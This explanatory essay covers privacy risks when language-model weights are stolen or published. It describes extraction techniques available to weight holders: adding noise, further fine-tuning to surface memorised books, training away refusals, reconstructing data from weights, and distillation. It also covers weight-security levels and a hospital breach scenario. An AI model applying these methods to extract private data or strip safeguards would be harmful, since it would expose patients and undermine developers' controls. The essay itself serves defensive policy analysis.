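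A reasonable policy would start by giving every model the same access restrictions as its training data. It would relax them for a particular model when there is good evidence that the model doesn't reveal that data, such as a small capacity, a differential privacy guarantee that covers whole patients, or tests by people with full access to the weights. The developer should have to provide that evidence, because patients cannot test the model themselves.

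Training a model on more records from poorly represented patients would make it more useful to them and less likely to memorise any one patient's records. NIH's terms already allow this, because they restrict who receives the finished model, not how many patients' records go into it.

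## What training data is exposed when weights are stolen or published?

Permission schemes work only while the custodian controls the weights. A hospital can close a researcher's account on a query system, but once somebody has copied the weights, the hospital can't stop them from using the model or find out what they learn from it.

### Three kinds of access

The weights hold the same information whoever uses them, but people can get at very different amounts of it.

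| | User of a service | User who also sees token probabilities | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | Price and rate limits cap it | Price and rate limits cap it | Unlimited |
| Evidence about a text the model almost never outputs | None | Its probability, if the service reports enough tokens | Its exact probability |
| Outside filters | Apply | Usually apply | None |
| Further training | Only if the company offers it | Only if the company offers it | Free to do any |
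| Can the company end access? | Yes | Yes | No |

An ordinary user learns about the training data only from the model's answers. If a passage has an extraction probability of one in a million, the user will need about a million answers to see it once, and a filter may block it even then. Someone who can see the probability of every token can calculate the passage's extraction probability by running the model over it once. Services that report probabilities often show only the few most likely tokens, so their users can usually learn more than they could from answers alone, but less than they could from the full set of probabilities.

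Exact probabilities matter most when training has left only a faint trace of a text. The patient's note from earlier has a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰, but without training on it, the probability would have been 1 in 10⁶⁰. Someone who holds a hospital's fine-tuned weights can calculate the first probability exactly and, if the hospital started from a public model, can use that model to get a good estimate of the second. But comparing the two helps only someone who already has the note or a close guess at it.

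Someone who holds the weights can also change them. Adding random noise to the weights recovered some sequences that ordinary prompts couldn't, and further training on unrelated novels led a chatbot to reproduce books it had seemed unable to reproduce. A company that sells fine-tuning lets its customers make some of these changes, though it can refuse a job or close an account.

Someone who steals or downloads only a model's weights doesn't get the rest of the service, such as chat logs or the documents that a search program would add to a prompt. Customers' conversations are exposed only if the company trained on them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists model weights, training data and customer data as separate assets to protect.

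### Working backwards from the numbers

A few researchers have tried to work out the training data from the weights without starting from a prompt, as extraction does, or a text, as membership inference does.

The best results come from small image classifiers. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used a theoretical result about certain simple networks. If training runs long enough, the weights settle, apart from their overall scale, into a sum over the training examples:

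weights = λ₁ × g₁ + λ₂ × g₂ + … + λₙ × gₙ

Here gᵢ describes how changing each weight would affect the network's score for the right answer on example i, and λᵢ is how much that example counts. Most of the λs can be zero, because only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes count. By searching for images that satisfy the equation, Haim and colleagues recovered a significant fraction of the training images from networks that sort pictures into two classes. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to networks with ordinary starting weights.

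The equation provides one condition for each weight. A language model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore gives 8 billion conditions, with nearly 1,900 unknown tokens for each. Training for such models also stops long before the theory's end point. Even for small networks, *Data Reconstruction* (2026) warns that the true examples may not be the only solution, particularly if whoever is searching knows little about what they should look like. It adds that models trained on fewer examples are more exposed.

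Text causes another difficulty because the search works by adjusting a picture's pixels slightly, and a word like "fever" can't be adjusted slightly towards "cough". In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore chose documents from a public collection instead of generating new ones. They assumed that the searcher has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and knows roughly how the developer trained the model. For each public document, they calculated how training on it would change the original weights. They then built up a set of documents whose combined effect would move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

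To test the result, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 1,000 documents chosen this way from 10,000. The table compares that copy with one trained on 1,000 random documents and with the model trained on the real data. In the first three rows, the fine-tuned model labeled the public documents.

| Task | Random documents | Chosen documents | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics (accuracy) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
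| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes (accuracy) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Telling good film reviews from bad (accuracy) | 55% | 64% | 81% |
| Predicting web text, 3 billion weights (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

Training on the chosen documents gave much of the benefit of training on the real data, but the documents didn't resemble the real data much. On the news task, their distance in meaning from the real data was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random documents and about 0.69 for real ones. So the method finds a usable substitute for the data, which might interest a competitor, but a thief would learn almost nothing from it about any one patient.

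The exception is when the public collection contains real fine-tuning documents. As Morris and colleagues mixed more of these into the collection, the chosen set came closer to the original. Someone who has many leaked medical notes might therefore be able to pick out some of the ones a particular hospital used to fine-tune its model.

People have also tried showing the weights to a language model. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small text models, one trained on each of Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs when asked about the training language, which Kundu attributes to prior expectation rather than anything in the weights. In the study Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts. Even a correct answer reveals very little of the training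 data. Picking one language out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and each of Kundu's models was trained on about 164 million characters.

None of these methods comes close to recovering a frontier model's training data, and no better method could recover all of it, because most of it doesn't fit in the weights. Prompting the model is still a far more effective way to recover a particular memorised text than analysing the weights directly.

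### Laboratories guard weights for what the model can do

RAND, an American research institute, published the standard reference on weight security in 2024. The report calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, because they take huge investments in data, algorithms and computing to produce, and a thief could use them directly. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack and five security levels. The levels range from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

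Theft also takes away the developer's control over misuse. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that whoever obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use any dangerous capabilities the model has. Neither argument depends on what the model has memorised. A model that could plan a cyberattack would need the same protection even if it had been trained only on Victorian novels and old textbooks.

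The 2026 policies follow this logic. Google recommends security slightly above SL2 for models that could cause additional severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for models that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities. It weighs each level against how much it would hinder innovation, and notes that other considerations may justify stricter security than the framework recommends.

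Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, active since May 2025, aim to prevent catastrophic misuse and keep weights from being illicitly obtained (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The security standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes (2026). When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and separated the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry needs. Its more ambitious security goals are now public targets rather than hard commitments. OpenAI describes protecting unreleased weights with encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person.

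Outsiders cannot easily tell how well these measures work. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and stressed that none of this was public.

Guarding the weights file doesn't fully protect the model's capabilities, either. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers. A distilled copy may do many tasks nearly as well as the original, but it can learn only from the answers it gets. A thief who takes the weights also gets memorised passages that distillation would mostly miss because they never appear in those answers.

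### When the contents are a second reason

A rule based on capability would give very little protection to a model that a hospital fine-tuned from one anyone can download. A thief would gain hardly any capability by stealing it, and the only thing worth stealing would be what the hospital added.

The added part can also be very easy to steal. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, while a typical adapter with 40 million weights takes up 80 megabytes. If a company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, copying the large model would take more than two days, which leaves some chance of noticing, but copying the adapter would take eight seconds. A company that stores adapters for thousands of business customers should protect them as securely as the customers' data requires, even if the underlying model is public.

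Unpublished research is different because the secret may be very small. Suppose a drug company fine-tunes a model on its laboratory reports, and the valuable fact is which of a million candidate compounds worked, which takes about 20 bits to specify. A test for long verbatim passages could find nothing, yet the model might still name the compound when asked. Once the company publishes the result, however, the weights reveal nothing new about the compound.

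With hazardous technical knowledge, it is hard to separate what the weights contain from what the model can do. The danger is that the model has learned the subject well enough to help someone use it. Quoting a page from a public paper would harm few people, and much of the source material may already be in such papers. Teaching the model to refuse doesn't remove what it has learned, so anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away.

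### Leaving hazardous material out of training

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data in several stages and trained language models on the rest. When they tested the models on a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, filtering was competitive with the best safeguards added after training, and it didn't reduce general performance.

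The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, as anyone with the weights could. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, about as much text as 2,300 novels. A model that never learned something has nothing to reactivate, unlike one that has memorised a book, so an attacker has to supply the material and teach it from the beginning.

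Filtering doesn't help if a user gives the model a document to read, because then the information is in the prompt. It also has to catch paraphrases, which can teach a model the same facts. Some harmful abilities don't come from text that can be separated from the rest. A model that writes persuasive letters can write manipulative ones, and no developer could filter out persuasion without removing a great deal of ordinary writing. *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtering complements circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output.

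When weights are published, filtering the training data has an advantage over every safeguard that depends on the company, because its effect remains in the weights after someone downloads them. Leaving patient notes out of the training data has the same advantage.

### A theft of a model trained on public web text

If someone steals a large model trained only on public web pages, most of the text they can extract was already available, such as licences, famous books and much-quoted speeches. The theft may also reveal which sources the developer used, which it might have wanted to keep secret.

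Some people could still lose privacy. If someone's phone number appeared on many pages that have since disappeared, the model may be one of the few places where it survives. But the thief would have to know what to look for, and people could probably have extracted the same number through the service before the theft.

The developer should tell the authorities quickly because of what the model can do. It can't sensibly notify every author on the web, and notifying them all would be misleading, because the weights contain nothing recoverable from most pages. If tests show that the model reliably produces a private person's details, the developer should tell that person.

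Deleting the training data after the weights are stolen would achieve almost nothing, because the pages are still online and the thief still has the weights. The developer would also lose the material it needs to check what the model memorised.

### A theft from a hospital

Suppose a thief steals the adapter that a hospital trained on 10,000 patient notes. The adapter has enough capacity to store all of them, but it probably stored some much better than others. If it stored patients' numbers as well as Tan and colleagues' adapter stored random eight-digit numbers, the thief's chance of guessing a number on the first try would rise from 1 in 90 million to roughly 1 in 4 million if the number appeared once in the training data. If it appeared 16 times, the chance would be about 1 in 6.

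The patients with the most notes are probably at the greatest risk, and they are often the sickest. The thief may also learn things from the notes as a whole, such as which rare conditions the hospital treats. A membership test could support a suspicion that a particular person was a patient.

Whether the weights count as personal data partly determines whom the hospital must tell. Under EU law, an organisation must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the people affected if the risk is high. American health privacy rules presume a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Unless the hospital trained the adapter with patient-level differential privacy, it would struggle to show within days that the risk is low. It should report the theft as a possible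 disclosure of the notes and tell patients plainly that the thief has a model trained on their notes, not the notes themselves.

The hospital has both the weights and the notes, so it can then calculate the extraction probability of every note, look for personal details that the model produces too readily, and contact the most exposed patients first. A low score wouldn't prove that a patient is safe, since further training might make more of the notes extractable.

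Deleting the original notes doesn't remove anything from the thief's copy. If the hospital deletes them straight after the theft, it loses its best way to find out who is at risk. But deletion prevents a later thief from taking the notes themselves, which would be much worse, so the hospital should delete the training copy once it has finished checking who is at risk. A hospital that deletes its training copy before any theft gets the same protection, but it shouldn't tell patients that their data is gone while it keeps the adapter.

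### Publication can't be undone

Publishing weights gives everyone the same access a thief would have, and the developer can't recall the copies. Someone who publishes a dataset can't recall it either, but they can read it first to see what they are releasing. A developer who publishes weights knows only about the training data that current tests can find in them.

Better tests can find more training data in the same weights. For OLMo 2 32B, counting near-copies and repeated tries raised the measured extraction rate about fourfold. A developer who had relied on the stricter test when publishing a model trained on patient notes could not have corrected the mistake. Morris and colleagues say it remains unknown how much information about training data open weights can leak, and advise developers to be cautious about releasing them.

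### Would this burden open release for no reason?

Supporters of open models can reply that applying this caution to all weights would do more harm than good. Most models learn mainly from public text, and average extraction rates are around 1% or lower. If every developer had to handle weights like a database of personal records, small laboratories and universities might stop publishing them. Outsiders would then lose their best means of checking companies' claims, since most detailed measurements of memorisation come from open-weight models. Even Google's framework, which is mainly about keeping weights safe, allows open release where the benefits outweigh the risks.

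This is a strong argument against a blanket rule, but it doesn't justify ignoring the contents. A hospital can't use a 1% average across the web to judge the risk to its own notes, which it may have used several times to train a small adapter. A sensible rule would depend on where the data came from. Leaving aside the model's capabilities, a developer who used only public text could publish the weights after checking for copyright problems and exposed personal details. If a developer used restricted data, even just for the last round of fine-tuning, the weights should start with the same restrictions as that data.

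The checks can be done with little computation. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so measuring the extraction probability of one in every hundred training passages takes about a third of one percent of the computation used for the original training. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on 10,000 notes could test every note with less computation than a single pass of the fine-tuning took.
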